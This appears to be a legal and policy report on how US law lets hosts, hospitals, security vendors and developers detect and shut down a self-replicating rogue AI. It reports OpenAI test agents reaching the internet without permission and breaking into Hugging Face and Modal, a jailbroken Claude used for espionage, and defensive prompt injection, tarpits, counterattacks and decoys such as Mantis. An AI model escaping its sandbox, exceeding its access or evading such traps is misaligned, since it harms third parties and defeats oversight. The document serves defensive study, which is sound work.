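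- a foreign host that rents servers to anyone who pays and ignores complaints.

The copies find one another through a domain name that the AI registered.

| Who | US cloud | Engineering firm's server | Home routers and PCs | Foreign host | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host or owner | Suspend the account | Disconnect and rebuild the server | Reset, update or replace the device | Could stop the AI but refuses | Contract for the cloud, ownership for the rest |
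| Hospital | Block the traffic, complain to the cloud company | Block the traffic, warn the firm | Block the traffic, tell the internet provider | Block the traffic | The act, for blocking and for sharing addresses |
| AI's developer | Help the cloud company recognize the model | Help clean up, if the firm agrees in writing | Help vendors detect the model | Nothing on the machine | The act, for sharing and for work with consent |
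| Security vendor | Nothing on servers the AI itself rents | Remove the AI, if the firm is a client | Remove it from PCs that run the vendor's software | Nothing on the machine | Clients' written consent, under the act |
| Internet provider | Filter attack traffic | Filter traffic or disconnect the firm | Warn or quarantine the customer | Refuse the host's traffic | Contract, with wiretap exceptions for monitoring |
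| Domain registrar | Suspend the domain | Suspend the domain | Suspend the domain | Suspend the domain | Contract |

The hospital's powers barely change from one kind of machine to the next, and someone else always has to turn the machine off.

### The cloud company's contract

The cloud company is in the best position to act, mainly because of the contract its customers accept. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent or poses a security risk to AWS's services "or any third party". The hospital counts as a third party even if it has never done business with AWS. AWS can also end the contract immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, or to comply with a government request.

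These powers do not depend on the 2015 act, so AWS would keep them if the act lapsed. The stolen card would be enough reason to use them, and AWS would not have to decide whether the AI is a cybersecurity threat or who owns a virtual server. Customers are also responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even if an intruder did it, so AWS could suspend an account that the AI had taken over from a real business.

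The contract also partly makes up for the lack of protection from lawsuits over defensive measures. AWS accepts no liability to customers when its services are unavailable. As far as the law allows, it caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the services concerned over the previous 12 months, so a business that AWS suspended by mistake would probably recover little. But the cap does not bind outsiders, such as a patient who missed treatment because the suspension took down a clinic's booking system.

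AWS has less freedom to inspect a server than to switch it off. It promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. Its acceptable use policy bans attacks on any network and allows AWS to investigate suspected violations. That would probably justify examining a server the hospital had named, but searching every customer's disks for the stolen weights would be hard to reconcile with the promise. The act's permission to monitor does not override the promise, because the act leaves contracts in force. AWS could still learn a good deal from payment details, traffic volumes and graphics chip usage without opening any files.

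A host may also fail to notice an agent that has broken into a customer's application but not the host's own systems. After OpenAI's agents took over an application on the cloud platform Modal in July 2026, Modal said that a customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet and that its own platform was not compromised, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). To Modal, the agents' programs would have looked much like the customer's own. Suspending the customer would have stopped the agents there, but it would also have shut down an innocent business's application.

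### What providers may read

Federal wiretap law limits which customer communications cloud companies and internet providers may read. The 2015 act overrides that law for cybersecurity monitoring. The wiretap law's exceptions for providers become important if the act lapses or if the AI has not yet done anything that counts as a threat.

The broadest exception is in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). It lets a provider's staff intercept communications in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. Courts have applied it to tracking intruders and to fighting fraud and theft of service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015). It therefore fits the case of the AI that rents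 a server with a stolen credit card, since this defrauds the cloud company even if renting a server is not a cybersecurity threat under the act.

The monitoring must be reasonable and have a "substantial nexus" to the threat to the provider. The manual cites a phone company investigating devices used to steal long-distance service. The company recorded the first two minutes of each illegal call but did not record legitimate ones, and the court approved. By analogy, a cloud company could capture traffic from the accounts it suspects, but it should not read everyone's.

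This exception protects only the provider's own interests. If the AI paid for its server without fraud and attacked a hospital on another network, the cloud company would have to argue that the attack also threatened its own systems or business. The company would do better to rely on the act, which covers threats to any information system.

Another exception would help an internet provider find customers with infected routers. A provider may record the fact that a communication took place, but not its contents, to protect itself, another provider or a user from "fraudulent, unlawful or abusive use" of the service. If the hospital reports the address of the AI's control server, the internet provider can use these records to list the customers whose routers contact that server.

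The owner of a hijacked computer may also let the FBI intercept the intruder's communications on that machine. This exception covers only people acting with government authority, so a security vendor cannot use it alone. The law defines the intruder, or "computer trespasser", as a "person" who enters a computer without authorization. Courts do not appear to have decided whether that includes an AI that no person is directing.

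### Standing consent on company machines

The engineering firm can disconnect its own server without anyone's permission. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the exposed passwords and access keys, and reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company did all this before it knew which model was attacking, so an owner does not have to identify an AI before removing it.

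But Hugging Face has specialists that an engineering firm would lack. Its staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. A smaller firm would more likely rely on a security vendor or a managed service provider, a company that runs its clients' computer systems for them.

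These companies usually get permission long before an attack, through a contract that lets them install software on the client's machines. They can then delete malicious files, stop programs or cut a machine off from the network. This consent satisfies the act if it is in writing and covers the measures the company uses. The U.S. Code defines a "managed service provider" as a company that gives "ongoing and regular support and active administration", but the definition gives the company no power to act on clients' machines beyond what the clients grant.

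The act does not require a person to approve each measure. Under the U.S. Code, a company may "operate" a defensive measure with the client's written consent, and the definition includes devices and signatures, which normally work automatically. A vendor could therefore send every client a rule that stops the rogue AI as soon as it appears. The vendor may build that rule from a warning someone else shared, subject to any conditions the sharer set. If the hospital described how the AI installs itself, the vendor could start looking for it on the engineering firm's server within minutes.

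The rule could be simple in this example because the weights are stolen and no client has a lawful copy. For a public model, the vendor would have to look for the AI's behavior instead of its weights. Behavior takes longer to describe, and looking for it leads to more mistakes.

Standing consent works for machines that the AI hijacks, but not for those it rents, because there the AI is the cloud company's customer and has no reason to hire a security vendor. Many home routers and other small devices have no vendor watching them either.

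Attackers can also take over the access that clients give vendors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, that compromised at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The group used the firms' administrator logins to redirect guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to infect the guests' devices. A rogue AI that took control of a large managed service provider could reach all of the provider's clients the same way. The act requires companies that operate defensive measures to secure them against unauthorized access, but sets no detailed standard for doing so.

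### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike has shown how quickly a vendor can reach its clients' machines and how much damage it can do there by accident. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent Windows computers running its Falcon software an update meant to help detect a technique that attackers use to control hijacked machines. The update contained 21 inputs where the software expected 20, which made the computers crash, often every time they restarted.

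CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Because crashed computers could not download a fix, staff had to repair many of them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online.

No known AI has spread nearly as fast as that update. If CrowdStrike had sent out a correct rule for removing a rogue AI, it could have cleared the AI from a huge number of machines within hours. But a similar mistake in such a rule might do more harm than the AI.

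CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and giving clients more control over when they install them. These changes make another mass crash less likely but also give a fast-moving AI more time. A reasonable compromise would be to let software disconnect a suspect machine automatically, since that is easy to undo, but require human approval before it deletes anything or changes how thousands of machines start up.

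The lawsuit that followed shows why the wording of the consent matters. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Delta alleged that it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike had therefore changed its computers without permission. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

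The 2015 act would give CrowdStrike little help with the negligence claim, because it does not bar lawsuits over running defensive measures. If Delta is right about consent, the update may not have counted as a defensive measure under the act, because it made computers unusable without their owner's agreement. A vendor that plans to remove a rogue AI automatically should therefore get specific consent to automatic removal and record which clients have opted out.

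### Home routers and PCs

Few households would notice that their router was relaying an AI's commands, but their internet provider might. If the household rents the router from the provider, the provider owns it and can usually update it remotely or replace it. The provider generally needs consent to change a router the household bought, but its terms of service normally let it restrict or suspend a connection that someone is using for attacks.

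Internet providers can get customers to clean infected devices by restricting their internet access. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues at Delft University of Technology worked with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that hijacks routers and cameras. The provider restricted some of these customers' connections and showed them instructions for removing the infection. Within 14 days, 92% of them had cleaned their devices. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who received nothing.

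A rogue AI would probably be harder to remove than Mirai, which normally disappears when the owner restarts the device. Removing an AI that could survive a restart might require a software update, and many old routers no longer receive any. Two weeks is also a long time if new infections keep appearing, though quarantine at least stops a device from attacking others while the customer works on it.

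PCs are easier to reach. Microsoft builds antivirus software into Windows, updates it automatically, and has used Windows updates to remove common malware since 2005. Users accept these updates in the software's license. Federal law generally treats an electronic agreement as written, but a court could still ask whether someone who clicked "accept" years ago had consented to this particular measure. Microsoft would have a strong argument for deleting a malicious program, since people expect antivirus software to do that, but a weaker one for deleting a model the user might have installed deliberately.

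### What the developer can do

When attackers use a model through the developer's service, the developer can do more than anyone else to stop them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The group had persuaded Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against a handful.

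Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its tools for detecting such attacks, and it published its findings in November.

Every instruction to Claude had passed through the company's servers. The company's records let it trace the operation and identify victims, some of whom might not have known about the break-in.

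The ten-day investigation was slow compared with the attack, in which Claude sent several requests a second at its peak. But Anthropic began banning accounts during the investigation, so the attackers did not keep every account for the full ten days. Anthropic has not said how long the group was active before the company detected it.

Anthropic often bans accounts for malicious cyber activity. It examined 832 that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only the cases with enough detail to study. But it cannot always tell an attacker from a customer. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole an access key to someone else's AI service account and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks. Anthropic reported that attackers in another breach went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

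OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face by halting its own test runs, but it reacted late. In late May, nearly two months before the company began stopping the runs, staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it plans to make some shutdowns fully automatic.

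Even a developer with good records may not find everything its agents did. Two weeks after OpenAI published the results of its investigation, researchers said the agents had visited other websites too (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

If the Chinese group had copied Claude's weights and run them on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and no logs of the attackers' requests from which to identify the victims. It could not have added safeguards to the stolen copy. It might not have known about the attacks until a victim found evidence and recognized the model's work.

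The developer of the AI in the example is in this position. It can still give hosts and security vendors a fingerprint of the stolen weights and describe how the model usually behaves. It can also offer its engineers' help to anyone who finds a copy. It might send the US cloud a copyright notice, as Meta did in 2023 when someone posted a tool for downloading its leaked LLaMA model, but whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. All of these steps depend on someone else to find the copy or switch it off.

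### How quickly hosts answer complaints

The hospital's complaint goes to the host's abuse desk, the staff who handle reports about customers. Large cloud companies have forms and procedures for these reports, but their contracts do not require them to answer the hospital within a certain time. The hospital is not the customer and usually cannot make the host act.

In January 2019 the Swiss project abuse.ch, which collects reports of malware from security researchers, announced that over ten months its volunteers had helped take down about 100,000 websites distributing malware. The sites had stayed up for an average of 8 days and 10 hours after the hosts received a report. Some large Chinese networks took more than a month to act.

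These figures are old, and hosts may respond faster to a hospital under attack than to a routine report about malware. Some hosts also act within hours, much faster than the average. Even so, at the pace of Palisade's test, about 54 minutes a machine, a single chain of copies could reach more than 200 machines in 8 days if no attempt failed.

Hosts have some good reasons to be careful, since they receive many automated reports, some of them wrong, and each suspension may take an honest business offline. If hosts suspended accounts quickly, a rogue AI could send them false complaints about the companies trying to stop it. A cloud company could reduce the risk by arranging in advance to trust reports from certain hospitals, security vendors and AI developers. It could also disconnect a suspect server from the internet first and decide later whether to close the account. The act's antitrust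 exemption would let competing cloud companies share evidence about the same attacker.

### How well clouds know their customers

A cloud company could stop some copies before they start if it checked who was renting its servers. AWS's agreement, last updated in June 2026, requires only a valid email address and a valid form of payment for an account. AWS may make further checks, but that clause does not require customers to prove their identity. These requirements would be easy for an AI with a stolen credit card to meet, since leading models handled cloud sign-up pages well in AISI's 2025 tests.

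Criminals use mainstream clouds too. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a French-speaking hacker had rented ten AWS servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that developers had left in the code. Downloading apps is not an attack on anyone's computer, and a host watching the traffic could easily have mistaken it for research.

The US government has tried to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write the rules. Three years later, the department proposed that US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who used their servers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was still pending when President Biden left office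 in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The rule would have helped only a little against a rogue AI. The reporting requirement covered training, but a rogue AI needs to rent only enough computing power to run an existing model. An AI could have avoided the full check by posing as an American, and might have passed it with a stolen identity. Checks would still make renting many servers slower and more expensive, and would give investigators records to follow. Cloud companies could get much of the benefit without a rule by checking only new customers who want powerful graphics chips, since few hobbyists need dozens of them right away.

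### Hosts that refuse

So-called bulletproof hosts deliberately ignore complaints, advertise this to criminals and charge more for it. No contract or consent gives the hospital, the developer or a security vendor any right to touch the foreign host's server that holds the AI's copy. A US court can order American companies to stop serving the host, but it has little direct power over the host.

Other companies can isolate the server without entering it. A host needs larger networks to carry its traffic, and those networks can drop it as a customer. In November 2008, two such networks disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several large spam networks, after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence. Worldwide spam fell by about two thirds almost at once. McColo soon reconnected for a short time through another network, which gave the spammers a chance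 to move some of their operations. Spam returned to its earlier level within months.

The domain registrar can also suspend the name that the copies use to find one another. Since April 2024, registrars' contracts for most international domains, such as .com, have required them to act promptly on good evidence that someone is using a domain for malware or to control hijacked machines. These contracts do not cover national domains such as .ru. The AI could also register spare names in advance, or have its copies contact one another by IP address, which requires no registrar.

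Governments have also had trouble with such hosts. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company it accused of renting servers to ransomware gangs. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to do business with Aeza. By November, according to the Treasury, Aeza was moving its infrastructure to a newly registered British firm, which the Treasury then had to sanction too.

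## How far can a company reach an AI attacker from its own network?

A company can lawfully use its own machines to deceive, slow down and identify an AI that attacks it. It goes beyond the 2015 act if it tricks the AI into damaging the computer the AI is running on or opening that computer to outside access.

A trap on the company's own server satisfies section 1503(b), but the U.S. Code also excludes any measure that destroys another party's system or data, makes it unusable, provides unauthorized access to it, or substantially harms it. These exclusions protect an attacker's computer too.

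### Decoys and fake passwords

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server, web page or account that a company sets up for intruders to find. Customers and employees have no reason to use it, so any visitor is suspect. A canary credential is a fake password or access key that works on the same principle. The company leaves it in a file and gets an alert when someone tries to log in with it.

Both easily pass the four exclusions, because the intruder comes to the company's machine and nothing changes on the intruder's.

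One recent design lets an attack succeed, but only against a copy of the target. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's code and plan decoys for it, typically for a little over $2. If a visitor then tried a fake password, opened a decoy or attacked a part of the application that Claude had marked as risky, a router sent that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy containing a fake secret.

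The team tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and targets | Break-ins without decoys | Break-ins with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, on the 40 applications used to develop the decoys | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, on the same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, on 20 new applications | 15 | 0 |

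On the 20 new applications, ARTEX's attack worked 12 times against the copy. The router usually identified ARTEX within half a minute. But each attacker kept a single identity, and an AI that switched addresses would look like a new visitor each time.

Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking the suspects would have worked as well. Ordinary repairs may provide much of the benefit. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let a small model attack a records service that leaked a real access key, and the model stole the records in all 20 sessions. Once the leak was closed, it failed in all 20. It also failed every time when a canary credential replaced the leaked key, so the canary prevented no additional thefts, but it let the service identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions.

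Decoys can also lock out legitimate AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent that already had a valid key found the canary, used it instead and lost access. A company may shut such an agent out of its own system, but section 1505 would not stop the agent's owner from suing over the mistake. Ghifiardi limited each lockout to 15 minutes, which is a sensible precaution when customers also use AI agents.

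A decoy could also help against an AI that copies itself. If the AI installed its weights on a company's decoy server, the company could take a fingerprint of the weights, share it with other companies and delete the copy, because it would own the machine. The company would have to keep the AI from using the decoy to attack anyone else, since victims could sue the company for negligence.

### Files that report when someone opens them

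A beacon is a file that contacts its owner when someone opens it. The simplest is a document with a link to a tiny image on the company's server. When a thief opens the document, their software fetches the image, and the server records the time and the internet address the request came from. Companies use similar links in marketing emails to see who reads them. More intrusive beacons contain a small program that collects details such as the computer's name and sends them back.

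Neither kind normally destroys anything or makes a computer unusable. The dispute is over whether either kind gains unauthorized access, and whether it amounts to the company running code on someone else's machine, which the joint statement in the Congressional Record rules out.

A beacon that contains a program probably fails this test, because the company's code runs on a stranger's computer and takes information from it. The company could argue that section 650(9) does not mention code and that a program that sends only an address gives nobody access to the machine. That argument is weaker if the program searches the computer for the information it sends.

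A beacon that contains only a link to an image is more likely to be legal. The thief's own software fetches the image, and the company learns little more than a website operator learns about any visitor. An opponent could still object that the company planted the link to make someone else's computer send identifying information without the owner's knowledge. A bill that would have expressly legalized beacons did not pass, so their legality remains uncertain.

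Beacons may also work less well against AI than against people. An agent often reads a document as plain text without loading its images, so the link does nothing. A canary credential is usually the better choice because it carries much less legal risk and still reveals the address the agent is connecting from. The alert comes from the company's own login system when the agent tries the password.

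### How Mantis misleads an attacking agent

An attacking AI agent chooses its next step partly by reading what the target's computers send back. The defender controls those replies and can plant instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection that attackers commonly use against AI products. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) turns it into a defense called Mantis. At about the same time, another team independently planted instructions in a honeypot to make AI agents reveal themselves.

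Mantis works in four steps:

1. It runs a fake service alongside the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw.
2. It waits for a visitor to exploit the fake service, which it treats as a sign of bad intent.
3. It adds an instruction to its reply, using formatting codes that hide the text from a person but not from a model.
4. The instruction poses as the next step of the attack.

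Telling an agent that it had almost succeeded worked better than telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Pasquini and colleagues thought that an agent was easier to steer once it had been given signs of progress.

In its stalling mode, Mantis sends the agent into a tarpit, a trap that wastes an attacker's time. Mantis instructs the agent to search a fake file system for valuable data that does not exist. Every folder contains more folders, with tempting names such as "credentials_dump". Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, which fills the model's working memory and raises the cost of running it. In the experiments, no agent turned back after entering the tarpit.

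In its counterattack mode, Mantis gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender remote control of the agent's machine. Agents often rejected an openly malicious command, so Mantis sent them instructions to download and run a file without inspecting it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested both modes against three attack programs, using GPT-4o and, for two of the programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy", and each setup ran ten times. Without Mantis, the agents captured the target in 6 to 10 of 10 runs. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of runs. For the tarpit, that meant holding the agent until it reached a limit of 30 rounds.

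The easy targets count in Mantis's favor because they made the defender's job harder, since an agent could quickly find the real flaw and never touch the decoy. The study's greater weakness is its age. Its models date from 2024 and had little protection against this trick.

### Which planted text stays within the act

Stalling an agent probably causes no substantial harm to the machine it runs on. The machine keeps working, its files stay intact, and whoever controls the agent can stop it. A tarpit increases the attacker's costs, but the Act's exclusions cover harm to computers and information, not financial loss.

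The counterattack falls outside the act because it gives the defender unauthorized access to another computer. Mantis runs a test command as soon as the connection opens, so the intrusion happens even if no employee looks at the machine.

The exclusion depends on the consent of the system's owner, and a company does not get that consent by deceiving a program, even if it can argue that the agent let it in voluntarily. Sending commands through the connection would also risk prosecution under the CFAA, for the same reasons as any other hacking back.

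Other instructions fall between these two modes.

| What the planted text tells the agent to do | Effect on the machine running the agent | Within the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy first | None | Yes |
| Keep searching fake folders | Uses time and computing power | Probably |
| Give up because the target is worthless | Ends one task | Probably |
| Collect details of its own machine and send them back | Reveals private information | Doubtful |
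| Delete the copy of the model on its machine | Destroys information | No, without the owner's consent |
| Run a program that lets the defender in | Gives unauthorized access | No |

The instruction to delete the model matters most for a rogue AI. Suppose a hospital discovers a sentence that reliably makes the AI erase its own weights. If the AI is running on a hijacked university server, sending it that sentence would destroy information on a computer the hospital does not own. Even if the university were grateful, the act would not cover the hospital unless the university had agreed in writing beforehand.

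Courts do not appear to have decided whether a plain-English instruction to an AI agent counts as running code on another system. An agent with control of a computer can turn plain English into commands, even though English is not computer code in the ordinary sense. A court would probably care more about what the company meant to happen on the machine than about the language it used. Feeding the agent false information about the company's own network is legally safer than telling it what to do to its host's computer.

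### Do these defenses work on current models?

An encouraging early follow-up, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), developed 15 techniques for misleading or detecting AI agents. Most did not use prompt injection. The defenses protected all 11 practice machines in the paper's tests. Some planted false logs to persuade an agent to give up. Others used passwords containing unusual characters that a person and a model copy differently, so a login attempt shows whether a person or a model read the password.

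Some of these techniques are legally riskier. Rare strings of text made certain models malfunction, which is closer to making a system unusable, though restarting the agent might fix it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also got agents to run untrusted code on the agents' own machines, which has the same legal problem as Mantis's counterattack even though it doesn't use an injected instruction.

Fixed traps had become much less effective by 2026. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried six common tactics, including fake files and planted instructions, on six recent models. On average, the traps influenced fewer than 4 of 20 steps in an attack. The agents noticed inconsistencies and went back to the real target.

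Wang and colleagues did much better with decoys that grew as the agent explored. If an agent tried to read a file that did not exist, a small model generated one consistent with everything the agent had already seen. The decoys absorbed about half of the agents' actions. Four attacking models had three attempts at each of 15 web applications and never broke into a real one. About 90% of their claims of success relied on fake evidence.

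These adaptive decoys raise no new legal problem if they only supply false information. The company is still inventing files on its own machine.

Planted instructions may still work if the defender keeps changing them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that rewrote its injected text after each failure. It got GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reveal every secret they were supposed to protect, and two of the three did so within ten rounds. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), researchers including members of a Google DeepMind team concluded that prompt injection was "quite far from solved", although models had nearly mastered some standard tests.

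Those studies do not show that a company could stop a rogue AI this way. The program could keep trying against a model that stayed put, but a company under attack may get only a few exchanges before the agent leaves or finds a real flaw. Extracting a secret from a model is also a different task from making an attacking agent abandon its goal.

Vulnerability to simple deception varies widely too. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, though five of those reports correctly identified another item as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The security company Horizon3.ai was more optimistic about deception. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers and concluded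 that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people.

The case is currently strongest for adaptive decoys and for routing attackers to a copy. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, so the published success rates may no longer hold. A company also needs its real defenses to work when an agent ignores the trap.

### Using a trap to identify the model

A trap can provide information about an attacker even if it doesn't stop the attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that ask an agent for information before giving it what it requests. One requires a written explanation before it will release a set of fake credentials. The agent's choice of words helps identify the model behind it.

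The traps also include a prompt for the agent to name its model. Its answer and writing style together identified the right model from a list of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, other tests identified the harness, the program that runs the model's commands, from a list of four in 92% of runs. One test measured how long the harness would wait for a reply. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped identify the model.

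This is well within the act, because the company only analyzes what the agent sends to its server. If the model runs through its developer's service, the company would know whom to ask to close the account. If the model is open-weight, security vendors could use the information to look for other copies.

The list limits what such a system can reveal. A rogue AI might be an unreleased model whose writing nobody outside its developer has seen. Developers could help by giving defenders samples of their models' behavior, including that of unreleased models, before an emergency.

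### When the attacking machine belongs to someone innocent

Suppose the attack on the hospital comes from an engineering firm's hijacked server. If the hospital used Mantis's counterattack mode, the hospital would be taking control of the firm's computer without the firm's consent. The act would not cover this, even if the hospital honestly believed the machine belonged to the attacker, and the firm could sue.

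The counterattack might not stop the AI anyway. If only the harness is on the firm's server, the hospital could take control of the server and see some of the agent's activity, but it would not get the weights. Pasquini and colleagues pointed out that a careful attacker could also confine the agent to an isolated environment, so the defender would control very little.

Even a tarpit can harm innocent people. If the AI is using a stolen account with an AI company, the account's owner may have to pay for the text the tarpit makes the AI read. If the AI is running on the engineering firm's graphics chips, prolonging the attack could keep them busy when the firm needs them. In most cases these effects are probably too small or indirect to count as substantial harm to a computer, but they are a reason for the company to limit how long a tarpit runs and to contact the firm as soon as it identifies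 the address.

An address from a beacon or canary credential needs the same caution. It may belong to the engineering firm or to a household whose router is relaying the AI's traffic. The company should use it to warn the owner or host and not treat it as proof of who is attacking.

### An AI that stays away

None of these measures can reach an AI that does not connect to the company's network. Some agents may also learn to avoid traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experimental attack agent, Rouxii, that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and in 19% without the clues. Other researchers have built agents that skip machines they suspect are traps.

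A company may be happy if an AI decides not to attack it, but the AI can then attack someone with weaker defenses. A tarpit that holds one copy of the AI does not slow the other copies. An AI that rents servers, earns money and attacks nobody may never read the text that companies plant on their own networks.

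## How have companies lawfully reached machines belonging to others, and how fast?

Companies have used court orders to lawfully disable criminal networks running on machines they did not own. In a civil suit, a judge can order domain registries and hosting companies to cut a network off. In a criminal investigation, a judge can let the FBI remove malicious software from victims' computers, often guided by a company's analysis. Judges have sometimes granted these orders within a day, but the investigations behind them usually took months or years, and some of the criminals rebuilt their networks within weeks.

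### How a civil takedown works

Most of the targets have been botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from the same operators, usually through a few control servers. Microsoft has filed around 40 cases against cybercriminals since 2008, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). It began using this method in February 2010 against Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. The cases generally follow the same steps:

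1. Investigators find the domains and servers that the hijacked computers contact for orders, and work out which companies control them.
2. The company sues the operators, usually as "John Does" because it does not know their names, and asks the court to keep the case secret at first.
3. It asks for a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendants. The judge can grant one if waiting to hear from them would cause immediate and irreparable harm.
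4. The order directs registries to lock the domains, or hosts to disconnect the servers.
5. The company points the seized domains at its own server, so that infected computers report there. It passes their addresses to internet providers, which can warn the owners.
6. The company then notifies the defendants. The order lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it or replaces it with a longer injunction. If nobody answers the suit, the company can win by default.

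Secrecy matters because operators who hear about a case will "just move everything off the domain", as Richard Boscovich, the lawyer who leads these cases, told Microsoft in an interview.

A company that sues needs its own legal claim. Microsoft usually sues under the CFAA, and also for trespass and trademark misuse. A hospital under attack could also sue under the CFAA, but it would rarely have a trademark claim or a team that can map a botnet. It could get help from its industry's information-sharing organization, Health-ISAC, which has joined several of Microsoft's cases.

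These orders normally require other companies to act on systems they already control. They rarely let the company that sued change anything on a victim's computer. Microsoft came close to doing so in 2013, after it seized domains used by Citadel, a program that stole banking passwords. The Swiss project abuse.ch complained that Microsoft's server was sending infected computers settings that unblocked antivirus websites, without the owners' consent. Some of those computers were in countries where a US judge has no authority.

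### Waledac, TrickBot and Lumma

*Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court* (Prince, 2010) reports that Microsoft investigated the Waledac botnet for months with the security firm Symantec and others before taking action. Microsoft sued on February 22, 2010, and a federal judge in Virginia granted the order the same day. The order covered 277 domains. According to the law blog Hack-igations (2011), it required the registry Verisign to lock them and hold them in escrow.

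Three days later, Microsoft had cut off most of the infected computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft topples Waledec botnet, for now*. Security researchers also had to disrupt the messages that infected computers sent directly to one another. By September, Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported no new infections since the takedown. But the operators may have moved on to another botnet. In 2011, Microsoft sued over Kelihos, a spam botnet so similar that some researchers called it Waledac 2.0.

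TrickBot was a much harder target. It had infected more than a million devices and helped criminals install ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Microsoft obtained its order on October 6, 2020, and announced the operation six days later, according to *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020). The company wanted to protect the US presidential election on November 3.

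Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 core servers investigators first identified. The other seven were hijacked household or office devices, which take longer to clean. Trickbot's operators tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. By October 18 they had taken down 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

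Yet within days of the announcement, CrowdStrike found that TrickBot's activity had risen steadily since the takedown, according to Dice (2020). The gang had the money and skill to rebuild quickly. On October 28, the FBI and two other federal agencies warned hospitals of an imminent ransomware threat from criminals using TrickBot and related tools. TrickBot kept running until early 2022.

Microsoft's server count and CrowdStrike's finding can both be right, because a gang can lose most of its servers and still launch attacks from the rest. Microsoft also seems to have achieved its narrower goal of keeping the gang busy until the election, though it is hard to know how much the court order contributed, because the US military's Cyber Command was attacking TrickBot at the same time. But hospitals need the attacks to stop, and the operation gave them little respite.

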